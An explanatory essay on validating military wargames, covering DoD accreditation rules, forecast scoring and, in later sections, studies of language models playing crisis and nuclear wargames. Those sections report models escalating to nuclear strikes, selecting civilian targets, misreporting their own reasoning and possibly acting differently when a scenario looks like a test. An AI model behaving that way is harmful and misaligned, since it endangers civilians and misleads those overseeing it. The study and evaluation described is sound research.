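The Department of Defense's instruction *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) sets the current rules for every model and simulation the department uses to support its decisions. Verification means checking that a simulation matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation means determining how accurately the simulation represents the real world, given its "specific intended use". Accreditation is an official certification that the simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose.

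The first version of Chretien's logistics program illustrates the difference. It measured the distance from a depot to a unit in a straight line. If the specification said that trucks follow roads, the program failed verification. If the specification called for straight lines, the program passed verification but would fail validation for most purposes, because real trucks can't drive over a mountain ridge. An army might still accredit it for teaching cadets that units need fuel, but not for deciding how many trucks to buy.

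A simulation is therefore valid only for a particular use, and so is a game. PAXsims' *Simulation and gaming miscellany, 24 November 2026* (2026) describes an article by Thomas Nagle about a Pentagon proposal to assess senior officers with wargames. A game that is good at provoking new ideas could be a poor test of officers, because officers who face different opponents haven't taken the same test.

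Validation also requires comparing the simulation with a "referent", defined in the instruction as a codified body of knowledge about the thing being simulated. For a missile, the referent might be a file of test results. The Defense Intelligence Agency has final authority over whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately, and each military service has final authority over how its own forces are represented. The instruction doesn't mention wargames or make anyone responsible for validating what a foreign leader would decide.

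### Checking a game part by part

At an October 2017 meeting of the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for defense analysts, a working group of experienced wargamers discussed what makes a game valid. In the group's report, *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), member Frederick Hartman writes that a finished game may not be valid for its intended use even if each process in it is valid.

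The scenario data are the easiest part to check. For a game set next year, analysts can compare the number of brigades with intelligence reports and the roads with a map. Gary Schnurrpusch, another member, thinks weapon ranges and hit rates in such a game should come from current tests. For a game set in the distant future, he asks only that these figures be plausible and obey the laws of physics.

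Analysts can compare combat tables with weapons tests, exercises and past battles, but these sources often give different results. Hanley, who was also in the group, cites comparisons in which data from exercises and data from combat differed by factors of three, five, seven or more. In the carrier example, the escorts sank 30 percent of submarines in mock attacks, which gave a 2.7 percent chance (0.3³) that none of three submarines fired. If the exercise overstated the escorts' success rate by a factor of three, they would sink 10 percent in battle, and the chance that none fired would fall to 0.1 percent.

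Umpires are harder to check, but organizers could give several of them the same orders and see whether their rulings agree. This would test consistency, not accuracy, because umpires with the same training may make the same mistake. A better test would be to disguise some real battles, ask the umpires how likely each attack was to succeed, and compare their answers with what happened. If an umpire gave twenty attacks an 80 percent chance each and only ten succeeded, that umpire's rulings probably favor the attacker.

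The players are the hardest part of a wargame to validate. In War on the Rocks, Bartels argues that human decisions depend on so many details of context, personality and experience that games "do not validate when used independently" of other analysis. Bartels's rule of thumb for sponsors is to use another method if they want a number.

That is good advice for a number like a missile's range or the tonnage a port can handle, which engineers can measure and players can only guess. It is too broad if the number is the chance that a government will make a certain decision. Nobody can measure that chance directly, and in Green's study role players forecast decisions better than experts who gave their opinions.

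A game as a whole may fail validation even if every part passes its check. The working group gives the example of a missile-targeting game that leaves out cyberattacks and electronic warfare. Even if every missile in the game performed exactly as in tests, a sponsor could still draw the wrong conclusion about which side would hit its targets.

Small errors also accumulate. Hanley uses a rough formula, taken from Koopman, for the error in a model's result:

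error in the result ≈ error in a typical variable × √(number of variables).

With 5,000 variables, each off by about 10 percent, the formula gives 0.1 × √5,000, or about 7. Hanley concludes that an analyst could trust the answer only to within a factor of about seven. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and that all the variables matter, so it does not precisely estimate the error in any real simulation. But it shows why adding detail can make a model less accurate, even if each detail is nearly right.

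### What the 2017 working group meant by validity

The working group's own definition of validity has little to do with such checks. Downes-Martin and colleagues list four conditions:

- The sponsor's objectives suit a game and drive its design.
- The players and staff play the game as designed.
- The analysis and reporting are honest and complete.
- The sponsor accepts the game as valid.

None of these conditions requires the game to agree with real events. A game could meet all four, conclude that Red will attack from the north, and still be valid by this definition if Red then attacked from the south. The fourth condition is especially odd, because a sponsor could make an accurate game invalid by refusing to believe it.

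The group separately defined a game as having utility if its participants gain value from it and people act on it in a way that has an observable effect on national security. Utility can be negative, since people may act on a misleading game. An accurate game can also fail to meet this standard. Hanley reports that a gaming agency of the US Joint Staff anticipated the 1968 Tet offensive in Vietnam, but this did not affect how American leaders pursued the war.

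The group called its definitions necessary but insufficient, so a game could meet them and still be inaccurate. Its main concern was deception. It defined a "malign" game as one that appears valid but leads an intelligent sponsor into bad decisions, for example because the people promoting a new weapon also serve as umpires. The group recommended independent reviewers with real power and advised against letting sponsors play Blue. Merle Robinson, a member, guessed that checklists and peer review would add about 20 percent to a game's development time and cost. That seems reasonable for a game that might influence a major weapons purchase, although reviewers can only catch mistakes they recognize.

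Two essays in the report propose more demanding standards. Hanley treats games and simulations as "pseudo-experiments", which people conduct in an invented world because they can't experiment with wars. To judge that world, he asks whether it contains the right actors, gives them the choices and information they would really have, and has accurate rules. He wants several experts to examine these features and look for points of disagreement. He accepts that a second run would turn out differently, since no two baseball games or wars are the same.

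Perla is more interested in what people conclude from a game. He distinguishes process validity, meaning that the steps leading to a conclusion were sound, from product validity, meaning that the conclusion holds up in the real world. He thinks critics who say games lack rigor are asking for process validity, but that product validity matters most. "Games do not predict—people do," he writes, and later events can show whether their predictions were right.

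People can apply Hanley's standard before a war, but experts can agree and all be wrong. Perla's standard is closer to what a sponsor needs, but it is hard to apply to a single insight, which may turn out to be right by luck. A fair test would require recording many predictions from many games and checking all of them. Perla also says that players will regard an insight as valid if they believe it enough to act on it. Dark Winter, the smallpox game, showed that such conviction proves little. Rubel, who called a model valid if it helps people solve problems, would presumably also want to know whether the players' later decisions improved.

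### Errors in old professional games

Nobody has such a record, but old rulebooks give some evidence of accuracy. Under the British War Office's rules of 1896, a frontal attack on artillery would bring heavy losses but "should not be considered impracticable". The Light Brigade had made such an attack in 1854, during the Crimean War, and suffered heavy losses for no military gain. The US Naval War College's rules of 1936 did not account for Japan's new Type 93 torpedo, which could travel 20,000 meters. The omission is understandable, since American officers didn't learn of the torpedo's range until 1943 and attributed some of its hits to submarines.

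Declassified tactical games from 1976 to 1984 provide a better test, because several of them covered what was apparently the same situation. In one comparison, a tank shot's chance of success ranged from 6 percent in one game to 96 percent in another. In a second, an anti-tank missile's chance ranged from 26 to 83 percent. Even without combat data, these gaps show that some of the figures were badly wrong. The midpoint between 6 and 96 is 51, so at least one game missed the tank shot's true chance by 45 percentage points or more, whatever that chance was.

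Games could also leave out a decisive factor, such as supply. Before 1973, a Soviet tank division had about 250 supply vehicles, compared with about 1,500 in 1980. A later replay with a hobby game suggested that a Soviet attack on Western Europe in the earlier period would have run out of supplies in about three days if NATO had fought. The professional games from that period whose rules are available didn't reflect this weakness. However, most of the professional games are still classified or lost, and the three-day figure comes partly from a game that nobody has validated.

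These examples are good evidence that professional rules have contained large errors, but much weaker evidence about how often the games' conclusions were wrong. A mistake about tank guns may not matter if the question is whether a government would agree to fight, and a list of errors leaves out what the rules got right.

Critics who judge a game in hindsight can also choose which events to compare it with. *Millennium Wars: Ukraine*, a board game from 2003, assumed that Russia would deploy perhaps 150,000 troops in Ukraine and that NATO would immediately send an equal force. After the fighting of 2014, which mostly involved small units, that scale looked completely wrong. In 2022 Russia invaded with a force of roughly that size, although NATO sent no troops to fight. Because the designer had not forecast a war by a stated date, critics can call the game a failure by comparing it with 2014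 or half a success by comparing it with 2022.

### What the Pentagon checks

In *Defense Analysis* (2023), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon ensures the quality of its wargames. Officials identified ten sets of guidance on running a good game, and the auditors found 13 principles common to them, covering design, play, documentation and analysis. Following these principles probably makes a game better, but doesn't show that its results are accurate.

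Officials also told the auditors that games are vulnerable to bias. One military command suspected that an aerospace company had used a game to promote systems it was selling. The Pentagon had a shared repository for wargames, but most organizations didn't have to contribute to it, and several officials in the services didn't know it existed. Officials who wanted to analyze many games about the same adversary couldn't do so effectively. Poor records also make it hard to compare old games with later events.

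The GAO made ten recommendations and lists three as implemented. The Air Force and Space Force have set standard education requirements for their wargamers. The Navy has introduced qualifications for people who direct, develop and analyze games, and in 2026 its war college developed a two-week introductory course. The other seven remain open, including the one on sharing data, for which the Pentagon had provided no update as of December 2025.

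None of the ten recommendations calls for the Pentagon to compare wargame results with later events. The department's leaders began promoting wargames in 2015, and five years later an article in War on the Rocks said "we still don't know if the department's wargames are working". Better-trained staff may improve the games, but training can't show whether the games work.

### Scoring a forecast

To test whether games improve forecasts, researchers would need forecasts that can turn out to be wrong. "Russia may test NATO's resolve" is too vague. A specific forecast would give, for example, a 70 percent chance that Lithuania will close its border with Belarus for at least seven consecutive days before a stated date. The forecaster has to record the number in advance, because people who know what happened tend to remember having expected it.

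A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score. If p is the probability someone gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score for that forecast is

(p − o)².

The forecaster's overall score is the average of the scores for all forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

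Suppose one group of experts plays a wargame about a Baltic crisis while a similar group discusses the same material. Both groups then forecast five events over the next six months. All the numbers are invented.

| Event | Happened? | Players' forecast | Discussion group's forecast | Players' score | Discussion group's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania closes its border with Belarus for a week | Yes | 70% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
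| Russia stops rail traffic to Kaliningrad | No | 40% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Germany calls up reservists | No | 10% | 20% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Someone cuts an undersea cable | Yes | 80% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| NATO holds an emergency meeting | No | 60% | 30% | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.132** | **0.116** |

The players did better than the discussion group on three of the five events but had a worse average score, mainly because they were too confident that NATO would hold an emergency meeting. Their probabilities add up to 2.6 events, compared with 1.8 for the discussion group, and two events happened. Levine would expect this pattern if playing through a crisis makes it seem more probable than it is. Someone who remembered only the border closure and the cable would conclude that the game had predicted events well.

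Five events are far too few to show which group is better. The average difference is 0.016, but the difference on a single event typically varies by about 0.18. With that much variation, a difference of 0.016 would need about 500 independent events to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. A difference of 0.05 would need about 50.

Rare events are a worse problem. If an event's true chance is 1 percent, a forecast of 3 percent will score worse than a forecast of 1 percent by an average of (0.03 − 0.01)², or 0.0004. Researchers would need about 400 independent events of this kind to detect that difference by the same standard, although a threefold error could matter a great deal to a government planning for war. Scoring therefore works better for fairly common events, such as border closures, than for the invasions that many games are about.

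Forecasters should give numbers, not words like "unlikely". Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, studied 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that replacing the numbers with broader categories consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Suppose a player writes "unlikely" to mean 5 percent, and a reader takes it to mean 20 percent. If 5 percent was the right probability, the forecast's score will worsen by an average of 0.15², or about 0.02.

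### Designing a fair test

Researchers should randomly assign experts to play a game, discuss the same material for the same length of time, or only read it. Each expert should privately record probabilities before and after the session. Researchers should also calculate a simple baseline from past frequencies. For instance, if Lithuania closed the border in two of the last ten half-years, the baseline for the next one is 20 percent.

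Someone who hasn't seen the game's design should choose the events. Otherwise the designers could pick events that their scenario covers well. The test also needs many separate games, because forecasts by players in the same game are not independent.

Most conclusions from games are conditional, which makes them hard to score. Researchers might conclude from a game about a Russian attack that Germany would hesitate for three days, but nobody can score this forecast unless Russia attacks. Researchers could instead game situations that are almost certain to arise, such as a scheduled summit or budget negotiation. They could also use games before a naval exercise to forecast which side would find the other first, and check the forecast against the exercise within weeks.

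Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose players give an 80 percent chance that someone will cut a country's undersea cables, and the government responds by guarding them. If nobody cuts the cables, the forecast will score badly even though the warning may have been right. The researchers could avoid this by withholding forecasts from anyone able to influence the events until the forecast dates have passed. No responsible government would agree to withhold a serious warning, so the test should use less important events.

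To score long-range forecasts, researchers must either wait years for the outcomes or use old forecasts. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) describes a study that used an older dataset of forecasts about changes in national borders and in which countries have nuclear weapons. Similar research on wargames would be possible if organizers had routinely recorded players' probabilities.

No published study appears to have tested professional wargames with dated events, probabilities recorded in advance and a comparison group. As early as 1974, *Gaming*, Brewer's RAND paper on games and forecasting, listed validation methods among the subjects that needed research.

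Green's role-play study comes closest, because it had clear outcomes and comparison groups. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, reports 105 forecasts from role plays and 357 from students using only their own judgement. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, adds a more demanding comparison with experts who systematically looked for similar past conflicts. Their forecasts were right 45 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for role play.

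But Green's conflicts had already happened, the students did not play professional wargames, and each role play produced a decision rather than a probability. The share of role plays that reached a given decision could be used as its probability. In the Dutch artists' dispute, 29 percent reached the decision that the real parties made, so that forecast would score (0.29 − 1)², or about 0.50, which is twice as bad as the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent. A fair comparison would also need the other methods' scores for the same dispute.

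Some practitioners think such a test would miss the point of gaming. In *The Use and Abuse of War Games*, CDR Salamander (2026) praises a *Naval War College Review* article by Charles Edward Gehrke, who argues that people have repeatedly judged games as forecasting instruments, a standard they are "structurally unsuited to meet". According to the article's title, games actually teach threat recognition.

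If so, researchers could test that skill instead. Before an exercise, players and a discussion group could each list the ten problems they think are most likely to disrupt it. Observers who haven't seen the lists would record what actually went wrong. If six of the players' ten problems occurred, compared with four of the discussion group's, that would be some evidence that the game helped. Repeating the comparison over many exercises would show whether the advantage was real. The comparison would also count the players' wrong predictions, four in this example, which Hanley's list of successful games leaves out.

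Analysts can also combine wargames with forecasting. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends using forecasting to complement scenario planning, not replace it. For example, players might identify a cut cable as the event that would isolate Lithuania, and forecasters with good records could then estimate how likely it is. The players wouldn't have to be good forecasters, as long as they found events worth forecasting.

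## Games played by language models in place of people

Some tests of wargames need hundreds or thousands of independent games, and few organizers can recruit people for more than a few dozen. An AI language model can play a role in a game much faster and more cheaply than a person. Hogan and Brennen (2024) had a model play HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about responding to an incident that involves AI, in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*. A small group of people needs at least twenty minutes to finish the exercise. The model took less than a minute on an ordinary graphics card, so it could play a thousand games in under 17 hours.

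Unlike RAND's automated players of the 1980s, a language model can read a scenario and reply in plain English, so it can play the loosely structured games that governments use most.

### How one system plays a turn

Hogan and Brennen's software is called Snow Globe. An organizer writes a scenario and creates the players, each with an optional "persona", a short description of who the player is and what they want. In one of their games, the players lead Azuristan and Crimsonia, two invented countries that want the same province.

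Each turn, the software sends every player's model the record of play, the persona and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" Neither leader sees the other's answer. If a country has a team, each member answers separately and a designated leader merges the answers. The software then sends all the plans to another model, which acts as the control team and is told to combine them into a plausible story of the next month or year. To get events that no leader ordered, such as riots or terrorist attacks, Hogan and Brennen add the sentence "Include unexpected consequences." The software adds the story to the record, and the next turn begins. After the last turn, the organizer can ask the control model about the game, for instance whether anyone consulted a lawyer. A person can take over any role, including control.

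This is free adjudication with a language model as the umpire. Hogan and Brennen report that the umpire sometimes repeats itself or invents plans that the players never made. A war in the record may therefore have come from the umpire and not from either leader. The software randomizes the models' output, so no two runs are identical, but the spread of results depends on the umpire model as well as the players.

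Hogan and Brennen tested whether personas matter by playing one year of the crisis 20 times with each of three pairs of leaders. Armed conflict broke out once with two doves, four times with a dove in Azuristan and a hawk in Crimsonia, and 14 times with two hawks. The gap between one and 14 is far too large to be luck, but a gap like that between one and four would arise by chance about a third of the time. Hogan and Brennen caution against trusting the raw probabilities much. The hawks' personas also told them to pursue their goals even if that meant starting a war, so the test mainly shows that the model follows instructions.

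### The studies of 2024

Two studies from 2024 shaped the debate, although developers have since replaced the models tested. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a single model play all eight invented nations in each 14-turn game. Each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers told the models in the prompts that their actions would have real-world consequences, and did not mention a simulation. They tested five models, running ten games per model in each of three scenarios: a neutral one, one following an invasion and one following a cyberattack.

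Each action had a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. A nation's escalation score for a turn was the sum of its actions' scores. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 over the game, and no model significantly de-escalated in any scenario. Nuclear attacks were rare, making up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. But they made up about 7 percent of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm.

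The escalation score can mislead because it is a sum. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without any violent actions, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4 even though it sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 apparently scored higher because it took roughly three times as many actions. The counts of violent and nuclear actions are a better guide to which model is more dangerous.

No people played this game. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar games tend to be more cautious than the models, but differences between the games could explain some of that. Rivera and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept.

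Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) directly compared language models with human players in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams as advisers to the US president. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats confront an American carrier group near Taiwan, and the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the teams choose a response. The researchers also had models simulate the discussions and decisions of whole teams, in 80 games for each set-up.

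They randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training, and whether China wanted to escalate or keep the status quo. Only China's attitude had a detectable effect on the human teams' decisions.

| Model | Actions with no significant difference in frequency from human teams | Varied features with the same result as for human teams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 3 of 3 |
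| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 3 of 3 |

The middle column overstates how closely the models matched the human teams. With this many games, if half the human teams chose an action, a simulated rate up to about 18 percentage points away would not have counted as significantly different. The last column is more encouraging because it suggests that models can get a treatment effect right while getting the base rates wrong, but the models matched only one real effect. The other two human results were "no effect", which is easy to reproduce.

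The simulated discussions were much less lifelike than the decisions. Players made short statements and almost never disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the teams did.

That seems to contradict Snow Globe's results with doves and hawks, as Hogan and Brennen point out. This may be because Snow Globe's personas gave each leader a goal in the crisis, while "pacifist" and "sociopath" describe a character and leave the model to work out what such a person would do. But the two games also used different models and different kinds of moves, and neither study tested which difference caused the conflicting results.

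Longer simulated discussions made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about as aggressive as the human teams, but the models also chose more actions in total, which made them less like the teams. A researcher could therefore adjust the length until one measure matched the human results and then report that the model behaves like people. To prevent this, researchers should fix such settings before they see the human results.

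### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models for the 21 games in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely inspired by the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose what it would actually do. The options formed a 30-step ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only verbal descriptions of the steps. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

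At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. At least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent of games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times an accident escalated a lesser action by GPT-5.2. Eight of the 30 options involved conceding something, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns.

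GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against the other models, but when there was a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem much safer than it was. The scenarios also differed, though, so the preprint cannot fully separate their effect from that of the deadline.

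The rules probably contributed to the escalation. Each turn, territory shifted toward the side that had chosen the higher action on the escalation ladder, in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A player that conceded would therefore usually have lost territory at once. In at least one scenario, the aggressor was also told that "this opportunity may not come again". A player trying to win such a game has good reason to escalate, whether or not it would do so in another game. The rules don't fully explain the escalation, because GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns under the same rules without either side going beyond nuclear signaling.

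*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) provides some evidence that a game's goals matter. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had models play two nuclear-armed neighbors with a border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely. In the first version, the players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided both war and demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

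They ran each version only a few times, and say their results cannot settle whether escalation comes from the models or from the games. Their game also differed from Payne's by letting players make up their own moves and choose their own objectives. They propose testing these two features separately in a few hundred runs of one scenario with one unchanging model. Half the games would offer a menu of moves, and within each half, some players would be given an objective while others chose their own. If nuclear use varied with the objective but not with the menu, Payne's 95 percent would mostly reflect the objectives.

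### Precise and wrong

Suppose that people playing a certain crisis game would escalate to war in 10 percent of runs, and that a language model playing the same game does so in 40 percent. (Both numbers are invented.) If p is the model's rate and n is the number of independent runs, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

| Runs by the model | 95% range for the rate of war |
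|---|---|
| 24 | 20% to 60% |
| 100 | 30% to 50% |
| 1,000 | 37% to 43% |
| 10,000 | 39% to 41% |

With 10,000 runs, the estimate is within about one percentage point of the model's true rate of 40 percent. It is still 30 points too high as an estimate of what people would do, and more runs will not reduce that error.

League and Dawson compare this to a butcher who weighs a steak with a thumb on the scale. Weighing it a hundred times gives a very precise weight that is still a few ounces too high.

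A standard formula puts bias and chance on the same footing:

typical error = √(bias² + variance).

For 10,000 runs by the model, the typical error is √(0.30² + 0.005²), or 30 percentage points, nearly all of it from bias. A single game with human players has no such bias, but its result can only be "war" or "no war", so its typical error as an estimate of a 10 percent rate is √(0.1 × 0.9), which is also 30 points. With these numbers, 10,000 model runs estimate the human rate no more accurately than one human game does. Twenty-four independent human games would reduce the typical error to about 6 points.

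The result depends on the size of the model's bias, which nobody knows in advance. If the model's rate were 12 percent, its 10,000 runs would be off by only about two points, and it would take more than 200 human games to be as accurate. The case for replacing people therefore depends on measuring the bias, which is impossible from the model's runs alone.

Comparing several models can partly test whether they play as people would. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. When models differ this much, at least some of them must be poor predictors of how people would play. Agreement would be less informative, because developers train their models on much of the same text and the models could share a bias.

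### The charge of a category error

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that treating games between language models as wargames is a category error. Ankit Panda studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Andrew Reddie helped run the SIGNAL experiment. They define wargaming as "a method for studying human cognition under strategic conditions", whereas games between models provide data about models. They think this problem is more basic than the bias, which might be fixable if models were merely inaccurate imitations of people.

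Language models may escalate in wargames because of the texts they are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would learn the threats but not the private doubts. This explanation is plausible, and Rivera and colleagues suggested something similar in 2024, but testing it would require training models on different texts and comparing how they play.

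Panda and Reddie are right that a result about models isn't automatically a result about people. But models may still be able to stand in for people, because a stand-in doesn't have to be the same kind of thing as what it represents. The students in Green's role plays weren't government ministers, but their decisions still forecast real ones better than experts did. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model is a good enough stand-in for a particular purpose.

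The argument is stronger when researchers want to know why players decided as they did. After a human game, players can explain their reasons, argue about them and admit to mistakes. A model will also give a reason when asked, but League and Dawson warn that models sometimes misreport their reasoning. Researchers may therefore learn little from a model's explanation about what produced its decision, and nothing about what a person would have been thinking.

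Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever play a matrix game as professionals do. People bring grudges and friendships, forget things, and think about survival, whereas Cohen thinks a model looks for the best way to reach a set goal. The point about goals does not fit all the evidence, since GPT-5.2 kept losing Payne's open-ended games by refusing to escalate. The point about forgetting is more persuasive, because an official who misremembers a treaty can start a crisis, and a model given the whole record is less likely than a tired person to make that mistake.

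Better language models may not be better stand-ins for people. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, argue that language models are rapidly approaching expert human ability in strategic planning and will one day surpass it. A model that plans better than any general could be an excellent opponent but still imitate a general poorly. In *Human vs. Machine*, the oldest of the three models matched the human teams on the most actions.

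### When the model is the subject

League and Dawson accept that researchers can learn much more about models from games between them than about how people would fight a war. Unlike Panda and Reddie, they would still count such games as wargames. They would change "human cognition" in the definition of a wargame to "decision-maker cognition", because they expect AI systems to advise leaders and make some decisions themselves. Panda and Reddie agree that researchers can learn about models from these games, so much of the disagreement is about the word "wargame".

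A defense ministry that plans to use a model as an adviser needs to know how the model behaves. For that purpose, the 40 percent in the invented example is the relevant number, and 10,000 runs are a good way to measure it. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) used games this way to study which targets models choose. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played 90 simulated crises set in three regions. All three models chose some civilian targets, which breaks the legal rule that attackers must distinguish civilian objects from military ones. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per game, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. The models also accepted more harm to civilians late in a crisis than early on. These results would help a military choose between the models, even if no human commander behaves like any of them.

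Researchers can also control a model's situation far more closely than a person's. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two invented countries compete for a resource called "oranium". The researchers wrote the first nine rounds, in which the conflict escalates. The model advises the only country with nuclear weapons and decides only the tenth and last round. The researchers vary only the language of the prompt, so if the model launches more often in one language than in another, the cause must be the language, chance or a difference in translation. Researchers could not repeat this experiment on the same person, who would remember the first time.

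Such evidence is direct, but it depends on the test conditions. GPT-5.2 seemed restrained until it had a deadline, and League and Dawson's players avoided war until Red had an objective. A test therefore supports a claim about one version of a model, with certain instructions, in a certain kind of situation. A ministry changes those conditions when it connects the model to live intelligence or installs an update. Models may also behave differently when a scenario looks like a test.

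Matlin and colleagues call for more research into the safety and interpretability of AI in open-ended wargames, because these systems could influence major decisions. An organization that uses language models in such games could be required to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case would specify the exact model, prompts and rules, and include the transcripts, so that an outside auditor could rerun the games and check whether small changes reverse the result. If a report used simulated players to predict what people would do, the safety case would also need evidence that the players resemble people, which more runs of the same model would not provide.

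### Looking for possibilities

Language models can be useful for finding possibilities even if they don't resemble people. Suppose a dangerous chain of events occurs in one of every 1,000 games. The chance of seeing it in 24 games is about 2.4 percent, while 10,000 games would almost certainly produce it several times. An analyst can then check the chain as they would a surprise from a human game, however often the model produced it.

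The search covers only the moves the model generates, though. League and Dawson report that in a set of Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model was apparently repeating history rather than responding to the situation. Even ten thousand such games might never show what else France could have done. League and Dawson propose changing historical scenarios step by step to find out when a model stops following the real events.

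Someone also has to find the interesting runs. Payne's 21 games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, or 37,000 words per game. At that rate, 10,000 games would produce 370 million words, too many for a team to read. Another model would have to sort the runs, and it might discard the strangest ones as errors even though those were the ones worth reading.

Panda and Reddie would keep people as the players and use models to support them. A model could draft scenarios, prepare answers to questions players are likely to ask, suggest how an adversary might respond, or search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when players' reasons did not match their decisions. These uses avoid bias in simulated decisions, although if a model suggests the adversary's responses, its tendencies could still influence the players.

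### Calibrating models against human games

Researchers could correct a model's bias if they knew its size and it stayed the same from one crisis to the next. In the invented example, the odds of war are 1 to 9 for people and 2 to 3 for the model, so the model's odds are six times too high. Suppose researchers play ten varied crises with both people and models and find a factor of about six every time. If the model then goes to war in 60 percent of runs of an eleventh crisis, its odds are 1.5. Dividing by six gives 0.25, so the researchers would expect people to go to war in about 20 percent of games.

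This would be an advance, because a modest number of human games would make thousands of cheap model games informative. The correction fails if the factor varies between crises. If it were 2 in some crises and 20 in others, the estimate for the eleventh would range from 43 percent down to 7 percent. The correction is also least reliable for unfamiliar crises, where researchers have the fewest human games to compare and the most reason to want a simulation. Each new model would also need its own factor.

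Researchers might need less than this if they only want to compare two versions of a game, since a bias that affects both equally cancels out. *Human vs. Machine* offers a little support for this idea, because all three models responded to China's attitude, as the human teams did. A stronger test would use human experiments that found several clear effects of different sizes, and check whether a model that had not seen the results could rank the effects by size.

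*Human vs. Machine* is still the most informative direct comparison between models and national security experts in the same game. It found broad agreement, many differences in particular actions, and almost no sensitivity to who the players were. But it covers one scenario and three models that are several generations old, so its results may be wrong in either direction for current models. Payne writes that the key to using models as a simulation tool "is calibration", but no people played the 21 crises, so there is no human rate to compare with the 95 percent. In September 2026, League and Dawson still described calibration as the great challenge. They proposed comparing models with human players, historical decisions and mathematically optimal play, and said that none of these would fully solve the problem.

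## What AI crisis games can be cited for

AI crisis games are wargames or tabletop exercises about an emergency or power struggle caused by advanced AI. Researchers can check a language model's play against that of human players, and human play against past wars, but the emergencies in most AI crisis games have never happened, so there are no real events to calibrate them against. Governments, research institutes and campaigners still cite these games, partly because they have few other records of how people might behave in such a crisis. How much a citation can establish depends on which events the players decided and which the designers wrote.

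### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising has one of the longest published records of any AI crisis game. It grew out of a free-form role play that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who include the game's three senior facilitators, report on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. They say the game is meant to explore plausible AI futures and to raise awareness of the catastrophic risks of advanced AI.

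Players form four teams, two representing states and two representing technology companies. A typical set is the United States, China, Google and Baidu. Each turn, every team writes up to two policy actions in its own words and decides how to direct its AI research. Teams commit to these choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep their own secret. The facilitator then resolves all the actions at once, taking into account each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

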